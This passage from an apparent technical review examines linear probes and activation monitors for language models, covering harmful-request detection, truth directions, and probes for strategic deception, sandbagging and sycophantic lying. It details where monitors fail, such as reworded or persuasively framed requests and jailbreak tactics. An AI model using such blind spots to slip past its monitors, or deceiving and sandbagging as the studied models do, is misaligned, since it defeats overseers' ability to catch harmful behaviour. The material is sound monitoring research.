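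Probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts than to harder arithmetic. A probe trained on one-operation equations had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple factual tasks, but a probe trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65 on three-operation equations. Even a probe trained on three-operation equations was poor at separating the true ones from the false. Much of the failure therefore reflects a weak signal in the harder equations rather than a mismatch between directions.

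The prompt also changes the direction. Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. In many layers, the probe directions for simple facts were then almost perpendicular to those found without the added text. With prompts that asked the model to judge the statement, the one-operation arithmetic probe reached a mean AUROC of 1.0 on simple facts, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly before, reached 0.96. Transfer to the counting tasks remained poor.

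Vicidomini plans to extend the untrained axis to arithmetic by changing the operation and keeping the numbers fixed, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4". The registered prediction is that the arithmetic axis will be related to the axes for stored facts, but less closely than those axes are to each other.

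## Harmful requests: ranking well and catching them at a low false-alarm rate

A monitor for harmful requests has to score everything that users send, and nearly all of it is harmless, so the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1 per cent false positive rate (FPR) matters more here than it did for truth or correctness. Two studies from 2026 compare simple readouts with trained ones on this task. On plainly worded requests, the difference of means almost matches a trained direction in AUROC but catches noticeably fewer harmful requests. The simple readouts do much worse on reworded requests, as do some of the trained ones.

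### Twelve small models

Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family has a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, whose weights were edited to remove the direction that triggers refusals.

The study used 100 direct harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca for fitting, and another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set has 670 harmful prompts, with 370 unused prompts from AdvBench and 300 from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. It also has 750 harmless prompts, with 500 from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest, whose harmless questions sound harmful. The fitting data included nothing from HarmBench, JailbreakBench or XSTest.

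To turn a prompt into one vector, Llorente-Saguer took the highest value of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens, which is called max-pooling. The optimised direction starts from the difference of means and moves so as to maximise a smooth version of AUROC, the average of

σ(w·(x⁺ − x⁻))

over all pairs of a harmful activation x⁺ and a harmless one x⁻. A clearly correct pair contributes almost 1 and a clearly wrong one almost 0. The result is a trained linear probe with an unusual loss function. The next table averages the results over the 12 models.

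| Readout | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| First principal component of harmless prompts | 0.665 | 0.011 |
| Random direction | 0.641 | 0.032 |
| Angle from the mean harmless activation | 0.607 | 0.003 |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 0.587 | 0.002 |

The last four readouts use no harmful examples to set their direction or score. Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the text. Guessing would have a TPR of 0.01, so only the random direction beats guessing by any margin.

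The difference of means retains 99 per cent of the optimised direction's AUROC above chance, 93 per cent of its SNR and 89 per cent of its TPR.

### How 0.007 becomes 0.09

AUROC averages the TPR over all FPRs. At most FPRs, both supervised readouts catch nearly every harmful prompt, so they can differ much only at low FPRs. A TPR gap that starts at 0.09 and shrinks linearly to zero at an FPR of 0.16 produces an AUROC difference of only 0.007 (half of 0.09 × 0.16).

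Small changes in AUROC have a larger effect on the TPR at a low FPR as AUROC approaches 1. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, raising AUROC by 0.001 adds about 0.002 to the TPR at 1% FPR when AUROC is 0.85, but about 0.01 when it is 0.98. Under the same assumption, the two AUROCs in the study correspond to TPRs of 0.67 and 0.74, a gap of 0.07, so we would expect most of the measured gap of 0.09 from the AUROCs alone.

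The shape of the score distributions can explain the rest. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, some harmless prompts score as high as harmful ones along the difference of means, and the 1% threshold falls inside this overlap. The optimised direction reduces the overlap, which raises the AUROC from 0.975 to 0.988 and the TPR from 0.654 to 0.834.

Optimisation raised the TPR by an average of 0.09, but the gain was between 0.14 and 0.19 in six of the 12 models and at most 0.025 in the other six. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, both readouts had a TPR of 0.857. Averaging the classes was therefore good enough in half the models, but one can't tell which half without also training a probe.

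These TPRs are much noisier than the AUROCs because only the seven or eight highest-scoring of the 750 harmless prompts set the threshold. For the optimised direction on the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the 95% confidence interval is 0.975 to 0.986 for AUROC but 0.455 to 0.840 for TPR. Bajwa and Poesio leave out the TPR at 1% FPR when a test set has fewer than 100 negatives, because a 1% FPR is then unreachable. Comparing two readouts to within a few percentage points takes thousands of negatives.

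The headline TPR also depends on the mix of sources, because more than half of the harmful test prompts come from AdvBench, which also supplied the fitting examples. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the optimised direction caught 87 per cent of AdvBench prompts, 65 per cent of JailbreakBench prompts and 60 per cent of HarmBench prompts. AUROC was still about 0.96 on each of the two unseen sources.

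### A direction that still ranks well but catches little

The gap between the two measures is widest when a direction comes from another version of the model. Llorente-Saguer took the difference of means from each base model and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. In three families this cost at most 0.010 in AUROC and 0.073 in TPR. In Gemma-3, instruction tuning had rotated the direction by 73 degrees:

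| Direction applied to instruction-tuned Gemma-3 | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Its own difference of means | 0.979 | 0.751 |
| The base model's difference of means | 0.922 | 0.175 |

The old direction retains 88 per cent of the AUROC's margin above chance but only 23 per cent of the TPR. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.922 would give a TPR of 0.37. The measured TPR is lower, so the harmful and harmless scores must overlap more at the top of the harmless range than Gaussian scores would. Someone who checked only the AUROC after the update might have kept a monitor that misses more than four in five harmful requests.

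The angle is a poor predictor here too. The rough estimate mentioned earlier for models after further training uses the cosine of the angle as the share of SNR kept. For an angle of 73 degrees, it would predict an AUROC of 0.72.

Other safety monitors also combine a high AUROC with a low TPR. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on Llorente-Saguer's test set but a TPR of 0.304, mainly because it gave high scores to the alarming but harmless XSTest prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes with AUROCs of around 0.9 caught fewer than half of jailbreak prompts at a 1 per cent false-alarm target. They also found that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts produces far more false alarms on real users' messages. A more cautious threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer positives.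 In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents had an AUROC of 0.943 on new requests. With a threshold set cautiously for a 5 per cent false-alarm budget, it caught 71 per cent of the positives at an actual FPR of about 2 per cent.

A monitor with a lower AUROC can still catch as many harmful requests at a low false-alarm rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set thresholds on 10,000 harmless prompts and tested monitors on 647 harmful requests reworded to state their aim only indirectly. A trained linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91, and a monitor based on class means had 0.83. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 43% of the harmful requests and the class-means monitor flagged 44%.

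Karne's data suggest why. The indirect requests that the model refused scored much higher on its internal measure of harm than the ones it answered. The class-mean monitor flagged 66 per cent of the refused requests and 24 per cent of the answered ones. The positives therefore mix an easy group far above the threshold with a hard group mostly below it. The hard group lowers the AUROC, while the easy group keeps up the TPR at 1% FPR.

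### Were the label-free readouts treated fairly?

According to Llorente-Saguer's figures, readouts are nearly useless when their directions come only from harmless prompts. One feature of the comparison helps these readouts and another hurts them.

Like the truth axis, these readouts need one bit of supervision to fix their sign. Llorente-Saguer took that bit from the test labels, reversing the sign whenever the test AUROC was below 0.5. With this many prompts, the correction would raise the average AUROC of a score with no signal only to about 0.51, but it can hide the fact that a direction reverses from one model to the next.

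The breakdown by source shows such reversals within one model, the base version of Gemma-3. The angle from the mean harmless activation had AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.758 for the six combinations of harmful and harmless source. If the sign were the same in all six, the pooled AUROC would be about 0.60, but it is 0.511. The angle must therefore have been larger for some harmful sources than for the harmless prompts, and smaller for others.

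Llorente-Saguer tested every readout at the layer where the difference of means did best on the validation prompts. This puts the label-free readouts at a disadvantage, because other readouts can peak at different layers. In the Qwen2.5 models, for example, the difference of means falls below 0.80 in layers 2 to 20, while a trained readout that scores prompts by angle stays above 0.95. But the label-free readouts scored below the supervised ones at every layer, so a better choice of layer could only have narrowed the gap.

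In the instruction-tuned and abliterated Qwen3.5 models, one label-free score, the angle from the mean harmless activation, separates all three harmful sources from XSTest with AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.971, but from Alpaca with AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.71. A monitor has to handle both kinds of harmless prompt with one threshold, and on the pooled test set this score had a TPR of 0.003 in one of the models and 0.001 in the other.

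*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), an earlier paper by the same author, reported far better results without harmful examples. It computed the first principal component of 200 harmless activations and measured each prompt's angle from it. The score was how unusual that angle was for a harmless prompt, whether larger or smaller, so there was no need to specify which direction indicated harm. In six Qwen models, the AUROC for separating AdvBench from Alpaca prompts was between 0.937 and 0.964, at the layer that did best on the test prompts.

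Punctuation may have produced much of that result. The later study found that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so the final character alone separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. The later study therefore removed final punctuation. The earlier paper doesn't describe doing so, and it read the activation at the last token, which for AdvBench would be the full stop. The earlier paper also found that the harmful prompts' angles were about a tenth as spread out as the harmless ones', as one might expect if the harmful prompts all end in the same token. The punctuation explanation remains an inference, because the pooling, the score and the choice of layer also changed between the papers.

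The random direction's AUROC of 0.641 beats that of the angle from the mean harmless activation and almost matches the principal component's. This may reflect another surface cue, prompt length. Longer prompts have more tokens, so max-pooling tends to give them higher values in every coordinate. If harmful and harmless prompts differ in length, even a random direction can partly separate them. Llorente-Saguer's baselines include neither length nor word counts, so we don't know how much either contributes to the supervised scores.

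### Two ways of pooling, 73 degrees apart

The direction also depends on how one turns a prompt into a vector. For the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer wrapped each prompt in the chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The study then compared the optimised direction for max-pooled activations with the difference of means at the template's last token. The two were 73 degrees apart on average. (The equal angle in the Gemma-3 transfer test is a coincidence.)

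| Direction | AUROC on max-pooled activations | AUROC on last-token activations |
|---|---|---|
| From max-pooled activations | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| From last-token activations | 0.940 | 0.991 |

Each direction works almost perfectly on the kind of activation it came from. The best direction can differ between the two methods because they produce different datasets, each with its own class means and noise. A max-pooled vector takes its coordinates from different places in the prompt, so it isn't the activation at any one token.

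The max-pooled and last-token directions also work on each other's activations, which is more surprising because they are 73 degrees apart, a cosine of only 0.29. But this angle doesn't account for the noise. On max-pooled activations, the last-token direction's AUROC of 0.940 corresponds to 67 per cent of the SNR that gives the max-pooled direction 0.990. If the max-pooled direction is close to the best one, that ratio puts the last-token direction about 48 degrees from it once the space is rescaled so that the noise is equal in every direction. Even at 73 degrees, the two are much more closely aligned than random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

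Llorente-Saguer also deleted the last-token direction from the max-pooled activations and fitted a new direction to what was left. The AUROC changed by at most 0.020 in all four models. This deletion could have destroyed the signal, unlike deleting a dataset's own difference of means, which equalises the class means by construction. The max-pooled signal evidently doesn't depend on the last-token direction. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the extraction method rather than a unique feature that the model uses to recognise harm.

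The choice of vector also affected detection more than the choice of direction did. With last-token activations, adding the chat template raised the optimised direction's mean TPR from 0.693 to 0.908, more than twice the average gain from optimising the direction.

### Reworded requests

The last token of the template comes just before the reply, so its activation may contain the model's decision to refuse as well as its assessment of the request. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found harmfulness encoded at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the template. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing its judgement of whether the instruction was harmful.

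They used the harmfulness signal to build Latent Guard, the class-mean monitor that Karne tested. At each layer, the score for an activation h is

cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The monitor averages this over layers. Dividing h and both means by their lengths turns each layer's score into a projection onto a difference of means, so Latent Guard needs no training beyond computing averages. Zhao and colleagues reported that it matched or beat Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier with 8 billion parameters.

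Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this claim on 15 instruction-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 readouts, which differ in method, training data and the token they read. The main test set contains requests whose new wording points to the wrong class:

| Rewording | Class | Prompts |
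|---|---|---|
| Slang, misspellings, dialect, technical terms or question form | harmful | 662 |
| An argument that makes the request seem legitimate | harmful | 750 |
| Jailbreak tactics | harmful | 300 |
| Jailbreak tactics | harmless | 300 |
| One or two violent or criminal-sounding words | harmless | 236 |

Every activation readout had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary held-out prompts, so they would have looked interchangeable on that test alone. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard with its original 100 examples per class had a median AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.959 on Llorente-Saguer's plainly worded ones.

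### From the class means to a trained direction

With 2,000 examples per class, Latent Guard reached a median AUROC of 0.65 at the last token of the instruction, and a regularised linear probe reached 0.809. This comparison overstates the benefit of training the direction, because Latent Guard also averages cosines over all layers, while the probe projects the activation from one layer.

Mishra and colleagues separated the two effects with a version of logistic regression that moves gradually from the class-mean direction to a fully trained one. They pulled the weights towards the class-mean direction w₀ instead of towards zero, by minimising

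log loss + ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²)

In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a Gaussian prior on the weights, centred on w₀ with standard deviation s. At s = 0.001, the prior is so narrow that the weights stay at w₀. At s = 10, the penalty has almost no effect and the data determine the direction. The layer, coordinates and examples stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the weights.

| Readout at the last instruction token | Median AUROC |
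|---|---|
| Latent Guard, all layers | 0.65 |
| Class-mean direction, one layer | 0.741 |
| Learned direction, same layer | 0.806 |

Of the 0.156 gain, 0.091 came from changing how the readout uses the class means and 0.065 from learning better weights. Comparing Latent Guard directly with the probe would have made the whole gain look like the result of training. But the 0.091 gain also depends on labels, because cross-validation had chosen the layer that suited the trained probe. Part of the 0.091 also comes from rescaling. A version of Latent Guard that rescales each coordinate and leaves out the early layers reached 0.70.

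When measured fairly, the class-mean direction keeps 79 per cent of the learned direction's AUROC above chance and 75 per cent of its SNR. The AUROC figure is close to those for hallucinated answers (74 per cent) and correct answers (79 per cent).

The learned direction moves further from the class-mean direction when the training set is larger. With the original 100 examples per class, the cosine between the two directions was 0.999, so training barely moved the learned direction. With a more varied set of the same size the cosine was 0.975, and with 2,000 examples per class it was 0.32, an angle of 71 degrees.

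With few examples, the choice of regularization penalty can be almost arbitrary. At 100 examples per class, every penalty that Mishra and colleagues tried had a cross-validated AUROC of about 1, so the choice depended on the tie-breaking rule. Choosing the strongest tied penalty made the probe nearly identical to the class-mean direction, with a cosine of at least 0.999. A researcher could then report that the class means match a trained probe when the two are effectively the same readout.

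### Word counts and sentence embeddings

A readout of activations should also beat a classifier that sees only the text. Mishra and colleagues trained such classifiers on the same examples as the probes. One used TF-IDF, the weighted word counts that served as a baseline for reasoning prompts. The others used sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate small model computes for a whole text, with logistic regression or a small neural network on top. The next table gives medians over the 15 models for readouts at the last instruction token, and all but Llama Guard 3 used 2,000 examples per class. The next subsection explains the last column.

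| Readout | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 32% |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.809 | 36% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 0.794 | 33% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.811 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 40% |

The word counts had a higher AUROC than the original Latent Guard in every model, although Latent Guard had only 100 examples per class and the word counts had 2,000. With equal data, the word counts' median AUROC is still 0.10 higher. But the two methods catch the same share of harmful prompts at a low false-alarm rate, so the word counts' advantage is in parts of the ranking that a monitor wouldn't use.

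The trained probes beat the word counts but only match the sentence embeddings. The logistic regression probe had a reliably higher AUROC than logistic regression on the embeddings in three models and a lower one in one model. With 500 examples per class, the best activation readout scored 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the embeddings. So for most of the reworded prompts, the activation at the end of the instruction adds little to what a small text model already detects.

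The exception is requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the sentence embeddings. The difference was reliable in all 15 models, but the probe needed 2,000 examples per class to achieve it.

### Comparison at a matched false-alarm rate

A monitor is worth adding only if it catches harmful requests that the model wouldn't refuse. The model's refusals also act as a detector, but with a single operating point. The median model refused 32 per cent of the reworded harmful prompts and 4.5 per cent of the reworded harmless ones. A monitor with a looser threshold could catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts of both kinds.

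Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, and then counted the harmful prompts it caught. The last column of the previous table shows the results. Latent Guard at the last instruction token did worse than the model's refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. The linear probe and the sentence embeddings roughly tied with the refusals.

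Moving the original Latent Guard to the last token of the template raised the median share of harmful requests it caught to 44 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the refusals. The median within-model difference was 7.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap between those two medians. Latent Guard was reliably better than the refusals in 12 models and worse in none.

The result depends on which harmless prompts set the threshold. For the median model, only about 24 of the 536 harmless prompts were false alarms. When Mishra and colleagues used only the harmless prompts with alarming words, the linear probe at the last instruction token caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the refusals did, but it caught 8 points fewer when they used only those with jailbreak tactics. The training set included many harmless requests that sound alarming, and the probe had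 learned to ignore alarming words but not jailbreak tactics.

The linear probe would have looked much better with a threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts. When the threshold was set so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of those prompts, the same share that the model refused, the probe caught 79 per cent of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the model had answered. But it also flagged 35 per cent of the harmless reworded prompts.

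### What the gain consists of

Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, h₁ the share of these that the monitor also flags, and h₀ the share it flags among those the model answers. The monitor catches r·h₁ + (1 − r)·h₀ in total, so its gain over the refusals is

(1 − r)·h₀ − r·(1 − h₁)

The second term is what the monitor loses by missing requests that the model refused. Any gain must therefore come from harmful requests that the model answered. For Latent Guard at the last template token, the median values are r = 0.32, h₁ = 0.94 and h₀ = 0.18. It gains about 12 percentage points from answered requests and loses about 2 on refused ones. (The result of 10 differs from 7.4 because the median of a difference is not the difference of the medians.)

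Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so many of those "answers" did not really answer the request. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that this rule counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in other words. Part of the monitor's gain is therefore an improvement on the phrase list rather than on the model. The audit can't show how large that part is, because it sampled from all answered requests, not just those the monitor had flagged.

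To find out whether the monitor reads the harmfulness of the request or the model's decision, Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models on the prompts that exactly one of them refused. For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's scores predict A's refusals on those prompts, and π_BA the same for B. If both models ranked the prompts identically, a ranking that was right for one would be wrong for the other, and the two AUROCs would add up to 1. The statistic

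Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

is therefore 0 for any score that the models share, including every text classifier, and positive if each model's scores follow its own decisions.

Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.05 at the last instruction token and 0.42 at the last template token. The second figure is close to the 0.49 for the probability that the model starts its reply with a typical refusal word. All the readouts with a Π of 0.25 or more caught more than the refusals, and none with 0.18 or less clearly did. Directions built to detect refusal caught about as many harmful prompts as Latent Guard.

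This explains an otherwise odd result at the last template token, where more training data made the trained probe worse:

| Examples per class | Latent Guard caught | Linear probe caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 40% |
| 500 | 44% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 44% | 30% |

The labels mark which requests are harmful, not which ones the model refuses. As the trained probe fit them more closely, its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12 and it lost the advantage of detecting the model's decision to refuse. The class means hardly changed, because the difference between refused and answered requests dominates them at this position. With 2,000 examples per class, the class-mean readout's TPR is about 145 per cent of the trained probe's, but it reaches that rate by detecting refusal rather than harmfulness.

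A readout of the model's decision repeats the model's mistakes. Under persuasive framing, the median model refused only 5 per cent of the harmful requests. Of the 750 requests framed this way, Llama-3-8B answered 366 that Llama Guard 3 missed and Latent Guard missed at both positions. For Qwen3-8B, the number was 568.

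## Deception and sycophancy: when fewer dimensions transfer better

A deception monitor will be used on kinds of deception that its training data lacks, so its score on other datasets matters more than its score on the dataset it was trained on. Discarding dimensions improves a probe's score on its own dataset mainly when labels are scarce or noisy, but it can improve the score on other datasets even when the probe had plenty of labels.

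Work on this problem usually starts from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained a logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations for true facts, each placed after an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. They then tested it on replies that the model wrote itself in four settings:

| Setting | AUROC |
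|---|---|
| Roleplaying a character who has a reason to lie | 0.964 |
| Reporting to a manager on a trade that used insider information | 0.999 |
| Answering when the manager asks directly about that information | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging, or deliberately answering some test questions wrongly | 0.983 |

This probe also detects things other than deception. It scored honest replies in these settings far higher than ordinary chat replies, and it often scored honest confessions of past misdeeds as deceptive. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the roleplaying replies instead, it did slightly better on the trading reports but much worse on sandbagging.

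Probes fail more badly on other kinds of lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement. On sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user, the probes had AUROCs of about 0.55. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement did better on sycophantic lying before the model's chat training, with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version.

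More training data doesn't help lie detectors transfer to new types of lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies told by models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Their average AUROC was 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. Adding training examples lowered the AUROC on new types by 0.015 to 0.028.

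### How a probe learns its dataset's own cues

Call the dataset that supplies the training labels the source and the one used for testing the target. Suppose two coordinates have independent noise with a variance of 1. Coordinate x₁ reflects deception, and the class means differ by 1.5 along it in every dataset. Coordinate x₂ reflects something that accompanies deception in the source, such as replies that begin with "No", and the means differ by 3 along it there. A source-trained probe gives the coordinates weights proportional to 1.5 and 3. The SNR formula then gives these AUROCs:

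| Source-trained probe | Source | Target without the cue | Target with the cue reversed, at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| x₁ only | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Dropping x₂ lowers the score by 0.13 on the source and raises it by 0.18 on the target without the cue. More source labels wouldn't help, because they would only make the weight on x₂ more accurate. Tuning the penalty on held-out source examples wouldn't help either, since x₂ improves the score there too.

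The source labels also don't identify which coordinate to drop, because both coordinates predict the label and x₂ predicts it better. The choice requires information from outside the source dataset. Dropping x₁ by mistake would lower the AUROC on the target without the cue from 0.68 to 0.50.

Ying and colleagues found both general and dataset-specific directions in real activations. They first extracted five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across all their datasets. After removing these and several directions shared by only some datasets, they could still find directions that worked on one dataset but were close to chance on the others. A probe trained on a single dataset can mix the general directions with the specific ones.

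### Selecting components for transfer

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested whether a better choice of dimensions improves transfer. Yoo and Skapars used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the layer-15 activations over each reply. The source was the roleplaying data, which had 172 deceptive and 59 honest replies after they removed ambiguous ones. The targets were the two insider-trading datasets and sandbagging.

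Yoo and Skapars ran PCA on the source activations and kept the first 100 components. For each component, they showed a language model, GPT-5-mini, the eight source examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A contrast between denying and giving details was rated 6, while one between medical-leave and project language was rated 3. No component was rated above 6. They kept the 19 components rated 6 in each of two runs and trained a probe on them with source labels.

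They also used target labels to choose components, while source labels still determined the weights. The search started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the target AUROC, stopping when the gain was 0.001 or less. It kept about 15 components for the trading reports and 14 for sandbagging.

| Readout | Use of target labels | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
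| Source-trained probe, all dimensions | none | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained probe, 19 components rated by GPT-5-mini | none | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained probe, components found by the search | choosing components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained probe, all 100 components | fitting weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The target-trained probe shows that the first 100 components contain enough signal to separate the classes well. The source-trained probe that uses all dimensions does poorly because its weights don't suit the targets.

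The 19 rated components did much better than the 19 with the most variance on both datasets in the table. They also did better than the remaining 81 components. Yoo and Skapars did not compare them with random sets of 19. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from using fewer components and how much from the ratings.

### What the 78 per cent measures

Yoo and Skapars report that the rated components close 78 per cent of the gap on the trading reports and 25 per cent on sandbagging. Gap closure is

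(AUROC of the method − AUROC of the source-trained probe) / (AUROC of the reference − AUROC of the source-trained probe)

Their reference is the search that used target labels, not the target-trained probe. For the trading reports, this gives 0.175/0.223, or 78 per cent. The target-trained probe scores higher, so the share closed is lower when it is the reference:

| Measure for the 19 rated components | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
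|---|---|---|
| Gap closed, search as reference | 78% | 25% |
| Gap closed, target-trained probe as reference | 76% | 21% |
| The same gap, measured in SNR | 65% | 17% |
| Chance-corrected retention of the target-trained probe | 87% | 44% |

Gap closure measures only the improvement over the source-trained probe. On the trading reports, that probe already achieved 47 per cent of the target-trained probe's margin over chance in AUROC, and the rated components raised this to 87 per cent. A reader also needs the AUROCs, because closing a quarter of the gap on sandbagging still leaves a weak detector, with an AUROC of 0.662.

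The measure becomes unreliable when the gap is small. On the replies to the manager's direct question, the source-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.874 and the target-trained probe 0.950. With only 38 honest replies, the standard error of the source-trained probe's AUROC is about 0.03, so the gap of 0.076 is too small to divide by reliably. Yoo and Skapars call the result on this dataset uninformative.

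### How target labels inflate the result

The search closes 97 per cent of the gap to the target-trained probe on the trading reports and 86 per cent on sandbagging, but Yoo and Skapars treat it as an upper bound rather than a transfer method. They chose components using four fifths of the target data at a time and measured the AUROC on the remaining fifth. This avoids the most obvious source of inflation, which is choosing and testing components on the same examples.

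Even with this precaution, a search can succeed when the source labels contain no information about the target. Suppose there are 100 components with independent noise of variance 1, and the target's class means differ by 0.2 along each. A source-trained probe gives the components weights of equal size, but with signs that are random relative to the target. About half the components then move the target scores in the right direction and half in the wrong direction, so the AUROC is about 0.50.

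If a search keeps only the 50 components whose signs happen to be correct, the difference between the class means is 50 × 0.2 = 10 and the standard deviation is √50, so the SNR is 1.41 and the AUROC is 0.84. A target-trained probe gets all 100 signs right and reaches 0.92. The search has closed 81 per cent of the AUROC gap by using target labels to discard components with the wrong sign. Testing on held-out target examples doesn't reveal this, because the same signs are correct on those examples too.

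Yoo and Skapars conclude from the search that a small transferable subspace exists, but the components it chose give reason to doubt this. The two insider-trading datasets come from successive messages in the same scenario, yet the sets chosen for them share no components. Across all three targets, five components appear in more than one set, and about four would be expected to if sets of the same sizes were drawn at random from 100 components. The search therefore seems to have found a different subset for each target rather than one subspace for deception in general. Repeating the search with shuffled source labels would show how much of its success depends on what the probe learned from the source.

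Yoo and Skapars ranked components by the size of their weights in a target-trained probe, then trained a new probe on the top-ranked ones with source labels. The same reasoning explains why the new probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes well in both datasets but in opposite directions. The ranking doesn't depend on the sign of the target weight, so it keeps such a component, and training on source labels then gives it the wrong sign for the target.

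None of this affects the 19 rated components, because GPT-5-mini rated them using only source examples. Their AUROC of 0.881 on the trading reports is therefore better evidence than the search's 0.929 that selection can improve transfer.

### Directions from personas

Dimensions can also be chosen using text from outside both the source and the target. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers tell a model to act as various characters, average its activations over each character's replies, and run PCA on the resulting vectors. The first component is close to the direction that separates the model's default assistant persona from the other characters.

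Mahadik and Skapars (2026) adapted this to deception and sycophancy in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* For deception, they used eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator; seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker; and the default assistant. Each persona answered ten questions about what to disclose, for example in a project handover. For sycophancy, they used five flattering or agreeable personas and five critical ones. The main model was Llama 3.2-3B, and they averaged its layer-14 activations over each persona's replies to get one vector per persona.

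Mahadik and Skapars used the persona vectors in two ways. The zero-shot readouts score a reply by projecting its activation onto a direction computed from these vectors, without using labels from the test datasets. One such direction is the mean of the harmful personas' vectors minus the mean of the harmless personas' vectors, so it averages over personas instead of examples. Another is the first principal component of the persona vectors. They tested both directions on five deception and five sycophancy datasets. Both scored above chance and transferred more consistently than the later principal components.

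The first component also separated harmful from harmless personas cleanly, although PCA doesn't use their labels. But the researchers had chosen personas that differ mainly in honesty or in flattery, so we would expect the first component to capture that difference. As with the true and false sentence pairs, much of the supervision comes from the choice of material. The researchers also tried other families of deceptive persona and found that adding more did not always improve performance. If they used scores on the test datasets to choose the final personas, the readouts are not fully zero-shot.

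The second use requires training. Mahadik and Skapars projected each reply onto the first three persona components and trained a logistic regression on these three numbers. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on every dataset for the same behaviour. Each behaviour has five datasets, so there are 20 pairs with different training and test datasets and five pairs with the same dataset for both.

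The three-component probe did better than a probe on the raw activations on most pairs of different datasets. The largest gains came on pairs where the raw probe had transferred worst. The three-component probe sometimes did worse when the source and target were the same dataset, and it also did worse on a few pairs where the raw probe had already transferred well. This pattern fits the two-coordinate example, in which dropping the source's cue lowers the score on the source and raises it on the target.

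The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Raw probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and the persona components helped mainly between groups. Mahadik and Skapars also combined all the personas into one set of components for harmful behaviour in general, which improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy. This is consistent with the poor transfer that Ying and colleagues found for sycophantic lying, because they tested factual answers that the model had changed to please a user, while the personas here flatter and validate people.

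According to the caption of the deception matrix, the gains come from the first component alone, not three. With one component, training can change only the sign and the threshold, so the AUROC must equal that component's zero-shot score, or 1 minus it, regardless of which dataset supplied the labels. Such gains would be evidence for the persona direction, but not for training a probe on persona components.

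### Is the raw probe a fair opponent?

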